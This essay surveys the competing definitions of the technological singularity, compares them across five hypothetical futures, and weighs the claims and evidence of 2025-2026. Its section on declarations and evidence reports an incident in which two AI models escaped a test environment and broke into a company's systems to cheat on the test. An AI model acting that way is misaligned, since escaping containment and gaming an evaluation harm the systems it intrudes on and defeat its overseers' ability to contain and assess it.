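The shifts to farming and industry also show that Ulam's phrase "as we know them" does little to distinguish a future singularity from earlier changes. Human affairs as foragers knew them did not continue for most of their descendants, nor did human affairs as farmers knew them in 1700. Whether they "could not" continue is less clear, since farmers took thousands of years to replace most foragers, and a few people still live by hunting and gathering. But if the phrase covers a future break in which people survive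 and live differently, it also covers these two shifts. "We" refers to whoever is speaking, so each major change ends human affairs as people before it knew them. A claim that the coming singularity is unique needs another basis, such as Vinge's expectation that humans will lose their leading place.

### The moment of fastest change

Another definition identifies the singularity with the single time when progress is fastest. It comes from the Extropians, a group of technological optimists who formed around a magazine that Max More and Tom Morrow founded in 1988. According to Extropy Institute's *Selected Items from the Extropianism FAQ*, progress accelerates through the same feedback between population and technology as in Kremer's model, but it must slow down as it approaches fundamental limits, such as the speed of light. The trigger is the approach of these limits, and the outcome is that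 progress begins to slow.

The usual model is the logistic curve,

X(t) = M/(1 + e^(−r(t − t₀))),

where M is the ceiling, r the initial growth rate and t₀ the midpoint. Its rate of growth is rX(1 − X/M). When X is small, there is little to build on, and when X is close to M, there is little left to gain. The product is greatest at X = M/2, which is called the inflection point. With M = 100 and r = 0.1, the figures are:

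| Years from the midpoint | X | Gain per year | Percentage growth | Exponential with the same start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −40 | 1.8 | 0.18 | 9.8% | 1.8 |
| −20 | 11.9 | 1.05 | 8.8% | 13.5 |
| 0 | 50 | 2.5 | 5% | 100 |
| 20 | 88.1 | 1.05 | 1.2% | 739 |
| 40 | 98.2 | 0.18 | 0.2% | 5,460 |

The yearly gain peaks at the midpoint, but percentage growth falls from the beginning, so the point of fastest growth depends on which of the two is measured. At the singularity, X can double only once more.

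Physical limits do not guarantee a peak. Sandberg notes that a civilisation spreading at the speed of light could reach a volume that grows only as t³. Percentage growth would then fall towards zero, but the volume added each year would keep increasing as long as the expansion lasted. The FAQ's inflection point requires a ceiling like M, which might exist if the number of useful facts to discover were finite. Sandberg adds that the inflection point would then fall within a historically brief transition from almost no technology to nearly all of it, which would also make it the start of a new stage.

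The physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis has tried to locate the turning point. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012), he presents it as what may happen instead of the singularity that Kurzweil expects. In *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity* (2026), he lists 14 milestones from the taming of fire to AI. He assumes that they are equally important, and that a milestone's importance is the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next one. Halving that time therefore doubles the complexity. On these assumptions, the internet, which came 28 years before AI, added more complexity than nuclear energy and the transistor, which came 46 years before the internet.

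Modis fitted the logistic curve's rate of growth to the first 13 milestones, which put the peak between the internet and AI. His curve puts the next cluster of inventions around 2050, 27 years after AI, and the following one about 35 years later. But all 13 points lie on the rising side of the peak, so the decline is entirely an extrapolation. The forecast also depends on how he groups events. He counts electricity, the telephone, the car and the aeroplane as parts of one milestone, and separating them would shorten the gaps. Sandberg reports that Kurzweil replotted an earlier list by Modis and concluded that the rate of change was doubling every decade.

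In his essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky objected to the inflection-point definition. He asked what makes the inflection point interesting apart from its definition, and what would follow from it. He argued that a school of thought needs premises and conclusions.

The FAQ's premises are the feedback and the limits, and adding the logistic curve gives it testable consequences. Modis (2020), in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, noted that an exponential trend implied major milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, and he saw none. His logistic trend put the next milestone around 2033, and he suggested that AI might be part of it, but his 2026 list dates AI to 2023. In 2012 he expected internet use outside the United States and the European Union to level off for some time at 33% of the population. Well over half the world's people are now online. He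 had allowed for a new wave of growth once poorer countries were ready, but if one S-curve can follow another, growth at the peak of the first need not be the fastest overall.

If the curve were right, progress could continue after the inflection point with less of the stress that rapid change causes, as *Tickling the Dragon's Tail of Complexity* suggests. Major inventions would come further apart, and people's experience would stay useful for longer, so the future might become easier to predict after the singularity. None of this follows merely from progress being at its fastest, because the fastest moment could also come just before a collapse. Yudkowsky's objection is therefore a fair criticism of the definition by itself, but not of the theory that Modis built on the logistic curve.

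## The definitions compared on the same futures

Yudkowsky objects to the inflection point in an essay that sorts the better-known definitions into three schools. Bostrom had made a similar division in 1998, and Sandberg drew on both for his list of nine meanings.

### Three ways of sorting the definitions

More and Vita-More (2013), in *The Transhumanist Reader*, reprint the comment in which Bostrom separated three things that people had called the singularity:

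- *Verticality* is a time when "the speed of technological development becomes extremely great".
- *Superintelligence* is "the creation of superhuman artificial intelligence".
- *Unpredictability* is the claim, discussed earlier, that beyond a certain time people can predict nothing except perhaps what follows from physics.

Bostrom thought that Vinge expected superhuman machines, extremely fast progress and unpredictability, but had not made clear whether all three were part of the definition. If the first two arrive and people can still predict a good deal, then either no singularity has happened because the definition requires unpredictability, or one has happened and Vinge was wrong about what it would be like. Bostrom called this a "purely verbal question", but he wanted it answered so that people would not misunderstand one another.

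Vinge kept the creation of superhuman minds and the claim that progress would become less understandable, but treated Verticality as a plausible side effect. This disappointed Hanson, who had hoped to test a definite claim about speed. In the email discussion by Finney and colleagues, Hanson concluded that Vinge seemed to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans".

In his 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky gave each school a modest core claim and a strong claim:

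| School | Core claim | Strong claim |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating Change | Technology feeds on itself, so the future will bring more change than people expect from their own past | Change follows smooth curves, so people can predict fairly precisely when new technologies will arrive |
| Event Horizon | Minds that surpass human minds will make the future different in kind | Nobody can predict such a mind without being at least as intelligent |
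| Intelligence Explosion | More intelligent minds can use their intelligence to increase intelligence further | Each improvement triggers, on average, more than one other of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction |

Small differences around the threshold of one have large effects. If each improvement leads to an average of 0.9 more, the process dies out after an average total of ten improvements, including the first. With an average of 1.1, the hundredth round alone adds about 13,800.

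Yudkowsky mainly argues that the core claims support one another, while the strong claims tend to conflict. Accelerating technology lets people build superhuman minds sooner. Those minds then speed up technology and help make a stranger world than human inventors would have made alone. A person can believe all of this without being able to predict when it will happen.

The strong claims conflict over how powerful computers will be in 2099. Suppose that computing power doubles every two years and that machines match human designers in about 2035, the date in Yudkowsky's 1996 illustration. Someone who trusts the smooth curve expects 32 more doublings by 2099, which would make computers about 4.3 billion times as powerful. But if the designers are machines that double in speed with each doubling of computing power, the same 32 doublings take 2 + 1 + ½ + … years, or just under four, and computers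 reach that power in 2039. Anyone who holds the strong Event Horizon claim has to reject both forecasts, because each predicts what superhuman designers will do.

Yudkowsky calls the Event Horizon the original meaning and credits Vinge with coining the word. But Ulam had used it in print in 1958, 25 years before Vinge's article in *Omni*. Vinge told the commentators in 1998 that the first such use he knew of was von Neumann's.

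Sandberg says a theory can combine several of his nine meanings. He labels the model in which machines overtake people at a steady pace as both an emergence of superintelligence and a phase transition. He labels Heylighen's model as accelerating change, self-improving technology and a phase transition. His list also includes ideas that fit none of the three schools, such as a crisis that arises from society's increasing complexity.

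### The main definitions side by side

| Definition | Trigger | Process | Outcome | What is unknowable | Can anyone forecast a date? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ulam | Progress of technology in general | Continuing acceleration | Human affairs as people know them cannot continue | Not stated | Not stated |
| Good | A machine that surpasses people at all intellectual work | Machines design better machines | Human intelligence falls far behind, and people need invent nothing more | How the later machines work | Roughly (he thought it likely before 2000) |
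| Vinge | A greater-than-human mind of any kind | Such minds create still better ones, at no set speed | The human era ends | What life afterwards is like | Within a range (2005 to 2030) |
| Kurzweil (2005) | No single event | Exponential growth at a rising rate | Technology permanently transforms human life | Which projects succeed, and what vast minds will do | Yes (2045) |
| Growth formulas | Growth whose rate rises with size | Hyperbolic growth | A different pattern of growth, or collapse | What replaces the old growth | Only a latest possible date |
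| New level of organisation (Turchin, Heylighen) | Separate systems come under shared control | Coordination and technology improve each other | A superorganism of people and machines | What its intelligence is like | Heylighen suggests about 2040 |
| Growth modes (Hanson) | A rare innovation that affects the whole economy | A jump to a faster exponential rate | An economy that doubles in weeks or months | Not part of the definition | Very roughly |
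| Inflection point (Extropians, Modis) | Progress nears its limits | S-shaped growth | Progress starts to slow | Not part of the definition | Modis puts it close to the present |

### Five futures

The following futures describe events without using the word "singularity":

- *Quiet superintelligence.* A superintelligence exists, but it makes sure that people go on working, voting and raising children as they do now. The economy grows by 3% a year.
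- *Automation boom.* Automation makes the economy grow by 30% year after year, but no mind surpasses the best human minds.
- *War.* A war with advanced weapons ends industrial civilisation for good.
- *Enhanced people.* Over 150 years, biological enhancement raises human intelligence far above today's highest levels.
- *Slow overtaking.* Over a century, machines overtake people at one task after another until they are better at everything. The pace never jumps, even afterwards, and people in each decade can foresee the next.

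In the table, "needs facts" means that more details about the future would settle whether a singularity occurred. "Too vague" means that even someone who knew every detail couldn't tell from the definition's wording.

| Definition | Quiet superintelligence | Automation boom | War | Enhanced people | Slow overtaking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ulam | No | Probably | Yes | Too vague | Too vague |
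| Good | Needs facts | No | No | No | No |
| Vinge | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Kurzweil (2005) | No | Probably | No | Too vague | Too vague |
| Growth formulas | No | Needs facts | Needs facts | Needs facts | Needs facts |
| New level of organisation | Needs facts | Needs facts | No | Needs facts | Needs facts |
| Growth modes | No | Yes | No | Needs facts | Needs facts |
| Inflection point | No | No | Yes | Needs facts | Needs facts |

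### Quiet superintelligence

Vinge's trigger has occurred, and so has his outcome, because people have lost their leading place. They live as before only because something more powerful allows it. In 1998 Vinge thought it plausible that humans and superhumans could live in the same area, and that people might mistake a superhuman mind for another force of nature. That last possibility makes the answer less certain, because in the scenarios he listed for Finney and colleagues, he grouped a singularity that nobody can recognise with one that never happens.

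There has been no singularity by Ulam's definition, because human affairs as people know them continue. There has been none by Kurzweil's definition either, because technology has not transformed human life. Growth also continues as before, without a break, jump or peak.

For Good, the answer depends on how the superintelligence arose. A line of machines that each designed a much better successor would be an intelligence explosion, even if nobody outside the laboratory noticed, but a single machine that engineers built and nobody improved would not. Under Turchin's definition, the superintelligence has created a new level of organisation if it directs what people do, but not if it only protects them from outside dangers.

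### Automation boom

At 30% a year, output doubles every 2.6 years and grows about 2,600-fold in thirty years, compared with 2.4-fold at 3%. This is a singularity in Hanson's sense because it departs overwhelmingly from earlier trends, although growth is only about nine times as fast as at 3%, whereas the shifts to farming and industry each sped up growth more than a hundredfold. Ulam's and Kurzweil's definitions probably apply too, because so many goods and so little need for labour could hardly leave human life unchanged. Kurzweil's 2024 definition does not apply, since nobody has merged with AI.

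Good and Vinge both require a superhuman mind. Bostrom considered a similar case in 1998, in which people have advanced nanotechnology but no superintelligence. He expected very fast progress by today's standards but no singularity, and Vinge agreed.

In the discussion by Finney and colleagues, Damien Sullivan imagined almost the reverse, a future in which human beings dissolve into "an inhuman soup of thinking abilities" while an economist sees only a modest rise in national product. A novelist who could no longer invent characters for such a world might call this a singularity, but anyone who looked only at growth would miss it.

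Steady growth of 30% is exponential, so it has no special date. But if the growth rate had first climbed along a hyperbolic curve, its levelling off at 30% would be the change that Johansen and Sornette describe. There is no inflection point while the boom lasts, because each year adds more than the last. Whether a new level of organisation has emerged depends on whether the automated economy also controls the people in it.

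### War

Ulam's definition fits this future almost word for word. Technology has advanced to a point beyond which human affairs, as people know them, cannot continue. The war also marks an inflection point, because technology will never again advance as fast as it did just before it.

Vinge took nearly the opposite view. In 1983 he wrote that a nuclear war would keep the future intelligible, and in 2005 he listed catastrophe among the ways the singularity might fail to happen. Brin, too, presented self-destruction as an alternative to a singularity. But Vinge also imagined two states racing to build a military superintelligence, spying on each other and taking ever greater risks in the final hours. If one succeeded and war followed, the war would be one result of a singularity that had already happened.

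By the other definitions, a singularity has not occurred or may not have occurred. War changes human life quickly, but the pace of technological change collapses, so Kurzweil's definition does not apply. Hanson's phrase "an overwhelming departure from prior trends" alone would cover a collapse, but his theory concerns innovations that speed up growth. The larger systems Turchin describes break up into smaller ones. Under the growth formulas, the answer depends on the war's cause. A war that arose from runaway growth could be the change of regime that the formula signals, but an unrelated war would only interrupt the growth.

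### Enhanced people

A singularity has occurred by Vinge's definition, because biology is one of his four routes and his definition sets no speed. In a comment in More and Vita-More, Hanson quotes Vinge as using "soft take-off" for a change that takes "about a century". Bostrom's label does not apply, but only because of the word "artificial", which does not describe the intelligence of enhanced people.

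Good's definition requires a machine, while Yudkowsky's core claim about an intelligence explosion also covers, for example, people who use brain–computer interfaces to design better interfaces. But enhancement that depends on human reproduction is slow. If each generation takes 25 years and is 10% more intelligent than its parents, intelligence rises by only 77% in six generations, or 150 years. At that rate, Chalmers's hundredfold increase would take 49 generations, or 1,225 years. Faster enhancement would require larger gains in each generation, or treatments that work on adults.

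Ulam and Kurzweil don't say how sudden a change has to be, so it is unclear whether one spread over 150 years counts under their definitions. Under the remaining definitions, the answer depends on how the enhanced people affect the economy and the way society is organised.

### Slow overtaking

When machines are better than people at everything, they are also better at designing machines, so Good's ultraintelligent machine exists. He argued that an intelligence explosion would then "unquestionably" follow, but in this future none does, so he was wrong about that.

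In this future, Vinge's trigger has occurred in a soft takeoff. But the change was easier to foresee than he expected, which raises Bostrom's question of whether it still counts as a singularity. Vinge called superhumanity the essence of the singularity, so by his definition it happened, though he was mistaken about its nature.

People who can foresee the next decade may still be unable to foresee the whole century. Suppose a forecast for one decade has a 90% chance of getting every important point right, and one wrong forecast spoils all the later ones. A chain of ten such forecasts then has a 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, chance of being right. If each forecast is 80% reliable, the chance is about 11%. People at the start of the century therefore face a prediction horizon, but those who live through it never reach one, because they can usually foresee the decade ahead.

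### Disputes about words, facts and values

Describing the events without the word "singularity" can show what a dispute is about. A follower of Ulam and a follower of Vinge could agree on everything that happened in the war and still disagree about whether it was a singularity. Their disagreement would be verbal, because no discovery could settle it. Hanson and Vinge could disagree about the automation boom in the same way.

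Hanson and Vinge's dispute about timing, a billion years against a few, is different because they would still disagree if neither had heard the word "singularity". Good and Thorstad likewise disagree about whether machines that surpass people would rapidly improve themselves, and Kurzweil and Modis about whether progress will keep accelerating. The speed of the change might determine whether anyone has time to adapt or correct a mistake. Yudkowsky treated it as a detail when he replied to Hanson that someone who accepts the slow version believes in the same event but wants it to happen "at a speed I'm comfortable with".

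People could agree about everything the quiet superintelligence does and still disagree about whether those who live as before, but only with its permission, have lost something important. Bostrom came close to this question when he considered a superintelligence without nanotechnology. He thought important features of the world could still change radically in a very short time, especially if experiences and thinking are themselves important features. Which features are important is partly a judgement about value, so neither a clearer definition nor more evidence can settle it alone.

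### Whether to keep the word

In the discussion by Finney and colleagues, Hanson complained that many people expected big, fast change but few agreed on what it was or why they expected it. He had tried to hold everyone to Vinge's meaning, but admitted limited success because many preferred to discuss their own. Yudkowsky contributed a parody of the Bible in which each expert sees the singularity "as if he himself had invented it".

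The meanings have continued to multiply. In *17 Definitions of the Technological Singularity*, Danaylov (2012) lists sixteen and invites readers to supply the seventeenth. He concludes that people use the term to "show (or hide)" their own ignorance. Transpolitica notes that Singularity University, a teaching organisation, uses the word for the disruption that a single technology, such as digital photography, brings to an industry. According to Sandberg, some critics want to avoid the term altogether.

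The proposed replacement terms have similar problems. Broderick prefers "the Spike", because a graph of exponential progress looks like one, but an exponential curve has no special point. *Excerpts from The Spike* also treats Bostrom's three claims as one: a machine improves itself, it becomes superhuman "in the blink of an eye", and the future becomes opaque. "Transcension" is too narrow for a general name, because it would fit the enhanced people but not the automation boom. Broderick reports that Sandberg used it for only one of three types of singularity, in which people become something completely different and unknowable. The other two were the inflection point and a "wall" that limits prediction.

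The word's history doesn't settle what it should mean either. Danaylov quotes Michael Anissimov, who argued that the original definition concerned greater-than-human intelligence that accelerates progress, and had nothing to do with life extension or nanotechnology. Yudkowsky thought the original meaning was unpredictability. Ulam's meaning is older than either of these, and if the oldest meaning were the correct one, a war could count as a singularity.

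A writer can instead keep the word and state its meaning. Transpolitica sets four conditions: an unprecedented break in human history, AIs that are comprehensively more intelligent than people, a change that lasts at most about a decade, and outcomes that are practically impossible to foresee. *The technological singularity definition* (2016) similarly combines discontinuity, acceleration and superintelligence. Such definitions make the writer's meaning clear, but none of the five futures meets all of Transpolitica's conditions. Slow overtaking does not, even though it ends with machines that are better than people at everything.

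Requiring several conditions also builds disputed predictions into the definition. If superhuman machines arrived and people could still foresee the results, Transpolitica would have to say that no singularity had happened, when it would be more useful to conclude that a prediction had failed. John Smart, another writer in Danaylov's list, requires only one of three conditions: technology starts to develop autonomously, surpasses human minds, or improves itself almost instantly. He predicts that whichever comes first will soon bring the others, but at least that prediction is not part of his definition.

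Defining the singularity by its trigger alone, and treating speed, outcome and unpredictability as claims about what follows, would be simpler still. But if the trigger is a superhuman mind, "the arrival of superintelligence" is a clearer name. Bostrom made roughly this choice in his book *Superintelligence*, which sets aside the "miscellaneous notions" associated with the singularity. A narrower term such as "intelligence explosion", "prediction horizon" or "explosive growth" usually improves arguments about the future. The best reason to keep the older word is that Ulam, Vinge and Kurzweil used it and the heads of AI companies use it now, so readers still have to work out what each of them means by it.

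## How anyone could tell that a singularity had begun

Each definition requires different evidence. Anyone could use growth statistics to check whether a singularity had begun by Hanson's definition. Good's requires a record of who or what designs the machines, Vinge's requires a comparison between machine and human minds, and the definition based on a prediction horizon requires a record of past forecasts. In *The Technological Singularity*, Vinge (2010) thought people still knew no more about life after the event than they had in 1993, but he considered the run-up to it easier to study.

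### The symptoms Vinge expected

In his 1993 essay, Vinge listed symptoms that people should see before the singularity. Machines would take over increasingly skilled jobs, leaving truly productive work to an ever smaller elite, until technological unemployment finally arrived. Ideas would also spread faster. When he began writing, a new idea took decades to reach the wider culture, and by 1993 it seemed to take about eighteen months, though he allowed that he might just be losing his imagination with age. Other artists would run into the same difficulty as science-fiction writers. He had heard comic-book writers worry about how to create spectacular effects once ordinary technology could produce anything visible.

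The evidence on jobs is mixed. ABC News reported in July 2026 that companies in industries from technology to airlines had attributed thousands of job cuts to AI. Marcus, in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, replied that employers boast about such cuts and then quietly rehire people.

Even a clear symptom would be weak evidence, because most of these changes could also happen without a singularity. Suppose that machines take over skilled jobs in 90% of the futures that lead to a singularity and in 60% of those that don't. Someone who thought a singularity was 50% likely and then saw machines take over skilled jobs should raise that estimate only to 60%.

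In his September 2005 talk, Vinge also listed signs that the singularity was failing to develop, including the collapse of large software projects and demand for hardware falling behind Moore's law. Spending on AI was enormous in 2026, so the second sign was absent.

Vinge expected the precipitating event to surprise people, perhaps even the researchers responsible. He imagined them protesting that all their previous models had been catatonic and that they had only been adjusting some parameters. But he thought the event would be too spectacular to leave any doubt that it had happened. In an interview reported in The Kurzweil Library's *When the Singularity happens, it will be ‘very obvious’* (2011), he suggested two signs: things start happening that no human can explain, or people turn up who say it has happened and can outperform you at everything. He also joked that if nothing had happened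 by 2070, believers would insist that it had and nobody had noticed.

Three years earlier, Vinge had been less sure in *IEEE Spectrum*. He wrote that if humanity, its networks and its databases together became a superhuman being, there might be no explicit evidence, and people could keep arguing over whether the singularity had happened. In the same issue, the roboticist Rodney Brooks recalled asking Peter Norvig of Google in 2007 whether the company had noticed any unexpected properties emerging in its vast network of computers. Norvig said it had not.

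### Nordhaus's economic tests

The economist William Nordhaus proposed tests that use published statistics. His paper *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, which circulated from 2015 and appeared in a journal in 2021, treats the singularity as a large break in the trend of economic growth, which he dates from when growth reaches 20% a year. In one version, computers become so cheap and so good at replacing workers that nearly all income goes to the owners of capital, and growth keeps accelerating because people can build more capital without limit.

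A forum discussion, *[Link post] Are we approaching the singularity?*, summarises six of his tests:

| What Nordhaus measured | What a coming singularity would do to it | What he found |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of productivity | Speed it up | It was slowing |
| Growth of wages | Speed it up | It was slowing |
| Capital's share of income | Push it towards 100% | Rising by about half a point a year |
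| Price of capital goods | Make it fall fast | Falling fairly slowly, apart from computers |
| Capital compared with output | Raise it | Slowly falling |
| Information technology's share of capital | Make it dominant | Rising, but over a century from dominance |

Nordhaus concluded that a singularity was not near, meaning not before 2100. Later productivity figures weaken the first result a little. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, American output per hour grew by about 1.5% a year from 2007 to 2019 and by roughly 2% a year over the next five years, but it grew faster still around 2000 without a singularity following.

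These tests would give ample warning of a smooth acceleration. In the earlier example of hyperbolic growth with φ = 1.5, the growth rate is 4% fifty years before the formula reaches infinity and 20% ten years before. The tests would give little warning if the acceleration began with a sudden technical advance. One participant in the forum discussion objected that Nordhaus used fairly short-term data and strong assumptions about how technology would change. The same participant still counted slow productivity growth as evidence against an early singularity.

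### The declarations of 2025 and 2026

In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman wrote, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." The essay dates from 10 June 2025, according to a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Sam Altman's a new blog post* (2025). He argued that AI was already helping people do AI research, and called this a "larval version of recursive self-improvement", the process in which AI systems build better AI systems. He said explicitly that no system was rewriting its own code without human help. He expected the singularity to happen "bit by bit", with people still loving their families and swimming in lakes in the 2030s.

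Altman's essay never defines the singularity, but its argument is close to Kurzweil's. Altman accepts, as Kurzweil did, that an exponential curve looks the same from any point on it, so its shape cannot show that a takeoff started in 2025 rather than 2015. His account has little in common with Vinge's wall, because he forecasts developments year by year. He expected systems with novel insights in 2026. By August of that year, according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026), OpenAI was briefing officials on a model that had solved or substantially advanced ten long-standing problems in mathematics and computer science.

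Demis Hassabis made a weaker claim, predicting that the singularity was near. Shivam reports that on 20 May 2026, after Google's developer conference, Hassabis placed humanity "in the foothills of the singularity" and described the progress of AI agents as a dress rehearsal.

Elon Musk posted "We are in the Singularity" on 22 July 2026. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) explains that he was replying to a post about recent AI advances. In one of these, two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to cheat on the test.

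Three days after Musk's post, Altman said on a podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity". ABC News and the University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026) date the episode to Saturday, 25 July, while the Jerusalem Post's *Has the AI Singularity Already Arrived?* (2026) puts it on the Friday. The Week wrongly places Musk's post a few weeks before Altman's remark. Shivam describes Musk as endorsing Altman's framing, though Musk posted first.

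Musk had been saying much the same since January, according to Axios, and Marcus traces similar remarks back to 2017. Musk repeated the claim at the end of July, adding that AI was "already superhuman at many things", and in November he announced the arrival of superintelligence and again welcomed people to the singularity. All of these announcements could be true if the singularity is a long period, but the earlier ones were premature if it is the arrival of superintelligence, as his November message suggests.

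Altman had not explained what he meant, so reporters supplied their own definitions. ABC News defined the singularity as a threshold at which technology can improve itself. The Jerusalem Post defined it as the moment when AI produces better results than humans can, and Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity* described it as a threshold beyond which people cannot predict the technology's progress. AI could improve itself without producing better results than humans, and it could produce better results while its progress remained predictable.

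### The replies

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said he did not believe the threshold had been crossed and doubted that Altman believed it either. According to Shivam, Russell pointed out that Altman had recently expected AI to be doing a "significant fraction" of OpenAI's research only by March 2028. This is a strong reply if Altman meant that AI had taken over AI research, but a weaker one if he meant the gradual process described in his essay.

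The Week reports that Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, dismissed talk of the singularity and of conscious AI as "made up". In March he had said that artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people in every area, had effectively been achieved. The two claims are consistent, since a machine can match people without being able to improve itself rapidly.

Marcus complained that none of the speakers had defined the word and that, as far as he knew, only he had asked them to. He then checked whether several definitions had been met. People had not merged with AI, as Kurzweil's later definition requires. They could still switch the systems off, and he thought greed was the main reason they didn't. He also thought people could still look ahead. As for Good's ultraintelligent machine, Marcus judged that AI had succeeded at no more than two of ten tasks that AI as good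 as the best humans should manage, such as making Nobel-calibre discoveries.

His method is sound, but such counts go out of date quickly. ARC-AGI tests whether AI can teach itself unfamiliar skills, and people score close to 100% on it. In late July, Live Science reported that the best AI result was 30.2%. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on a setup adapted to the company's models, as Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) recorded in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

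A few experts sided with Altman. Yaniv Romano of the Technion told The Jerusalem Post that the singularity might have arrived, because AI could solve mathematical problems that people could not. Van Rooyen (2026), in *SA experts split on whether the singularity has begun*, found two specialists who agreed on the test for a singularity but disagreed about the result. Their dispute was therefore about the facts, while most of the others were at least partly about what "singularity" means.

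### Crossing a horizon without noticing

Bostrom told Business Insider, in comments quoted by The Week, that he doubted people could know exactly when they had entered the singularity. He compared it to falling into a black hole, where a traveller crosses the event horizon and is permanently cut off from the rest of the universe, yet "everything still seems the same as before".

If the comparison with a black hole's horizon holds, the normality of daily life is no evidence either way about whether the singularity has begun. An event that nobody feels can still be detectable. Physicists can calculate where a black hole's horizon lies from its mass, but nobody has a comparable theory of history, so a claim that humanity has crossed such a horizon needs some other test.

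This kind of singularity differs from the others in that nobody can go back, and people could test that claim by trying. If governments halted AI development and kept it halted, the claim would be false. A serious attempt that failed would make it more credible, though someone who still believed the development could be controlled could answer that governments should have tried harder.

Anyone applying the test also has to say what is preventing a return. In July 2026, more than 1,100 researchers at AI companies asked governments to prepare ways of slowing development. One of them, Leo Gao of OpenAI, wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". The off switch could work, as Marcus says, even if Gao is right that nobody will use it alone. Vinge argued in 1993 that competition would defeat any ban. If competitive pressure is enough to count as a horizon, humanity probably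 crossed it long before 2025, at a time when no machine was close to superintelligence. Altman's sentence might then be true, but readers couldn't learn from it what had changed.

### Evidence of self-improvement

The Hugging Face incident is poor evidence for Good's process, although many people saw it as a sign of runaway AI. The models took about 17,600 actions over several days and changed tactics whenever something blocked them, but they were still pursuing the score that people had set as their goal, and they did not design a better model. Jon Crowcroft, a computer scientist at Cambridge, told Live Science that the escape showed incompetent security.

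Better evidence comes from measurements of research work. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR (2026) reported in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, that this horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months on its largely software tasks. The horizon had been about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people it tested.

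Going from one hour to 27 in twenty months takes about 4.75 doublings, or one every 4.2 months. The current pace therefore looks somewhat faster than the average, although the change of tasks makes the comparison rough. A runaway would require the doubling times to keep shrinking because of the machines' own work. If a laboratory doubles its computing budget while AI makes each experiment 1.5 times as useful, progress may triple, but only the factor of 1.5 comes from AI speeding up its own development.

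AI is clearly contributing to AI development. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, reproduces a chart showing that the median OpenAI researcher's daily spending on AI rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August. But code and spending measure activity, and eight times as much code does not necessarily make the next model arrive eight times sooner.

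Choosing which experiments to run had seemed harder to automate than writing code. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested this skill in *TasteVal*, published in October, with eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model or human expert being tested designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, but the same coding agent ran the experiments for everyone, which separated judgement from programming skill. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 used computing power for experiments 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task by any of 24 experts. That efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

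This result is directly relevant to the bottleneck that Eth and Davidson considered, because a researcher who needs less than half the computing power for an experiment waits less for a computer. But it doesn't remove the bottleneck, and other people had chosen the eight tasks. Axios noted in August that humans still selected research goals, checked results and ran the computing infrastructure. Anthropic says "we are not there yet" about fully autonomous self-improvement.

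Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter of the University of Sydney object that AI cannot yet learn as it goes along or make itself smarter. Bostrom made a similar point when he compared using current AI to working with a brilliant recruit who is always on their first day. These are real limitations, but Good's process doesn't require a machine to change itself, because a model that learned nothing after training could still design a better successor.

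### Evidence from forecasts

Forecasts should get worse as people approach a prediction horizon. Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) scored eighteen months of predictions. Superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of prediction, and the general public made the largest errors. AI experts did better but still expected too little, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count they had reached $100 billion by July.

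Errors in one direction are different from unpredictability. Statisticians divide the average squared error of a set of forecasts into two parts:

average squared error = bias² + variance,

where the bias is the average error and the variance measures how widely the errors scatter around it. Suppose that three events arrive 5, 6 and 7 months before the forecast dates. The average squared error is about 36.7, and 36 of that is bias. A forecaster who simply moves every date forward by six months will be wrong by a month at most. If the events had arrived 8 months early, 7 months late and 1 month late, the average squared error would be 38, nearly the same, but the bias would be zero and no such correction would help.

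Todd's findings look mostly like bias, and the company leaders' record shows that an accurate forecast was possible. But it is unclear how much to correct for that bias. Todd, who had expected more than most, predicted a score of 32% on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath by the end of 2026. Models reached 94% by September, an error too large to fix by moving his date a few months.

A single scorecard can't show whether a horizon is approaching. Someone would have to repeat the exercise and find that forecasts once useful five years ahead had become useful only one year ahead, even after correcting for past bias. And Todd's forecasts concern revenue and test scores before superintelligence arrives, so they cannot test Vinge's claim about life afterwards.

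### What the evidence decides

World output grew by a little over 3% in 2025, according to the International Monetary Fund, far below Nordhaus's 20% and Davidson's 30% threshold for explosive growth. Statisticians could hardly miss growth that fast, because at 30% a year output rises by 6.8% in a single quarter, compared with 0.7% at 3%. If the economy doubled every three weeks, as Hanson thinks possible, it would grow about twentyfold in a quarter, before anyone had published the figures. But slow growth is weak evidence about whether Good's process has begun, because that process could run inside a laboratory before it affected output.

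| Definition | What would count as evidence | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology measurably speeds its own development | Met within AI research, but not across the economy |
| Ulam | Familiar human affairs can no longer continue | Not met |
| Good | A machine better than people at all intellectual work, which designs better ones | Not met, though AI does part of the design work |
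| Vinge | A greater-than-human mind | Not met by any known machine, and undecided for networks of people and machines |
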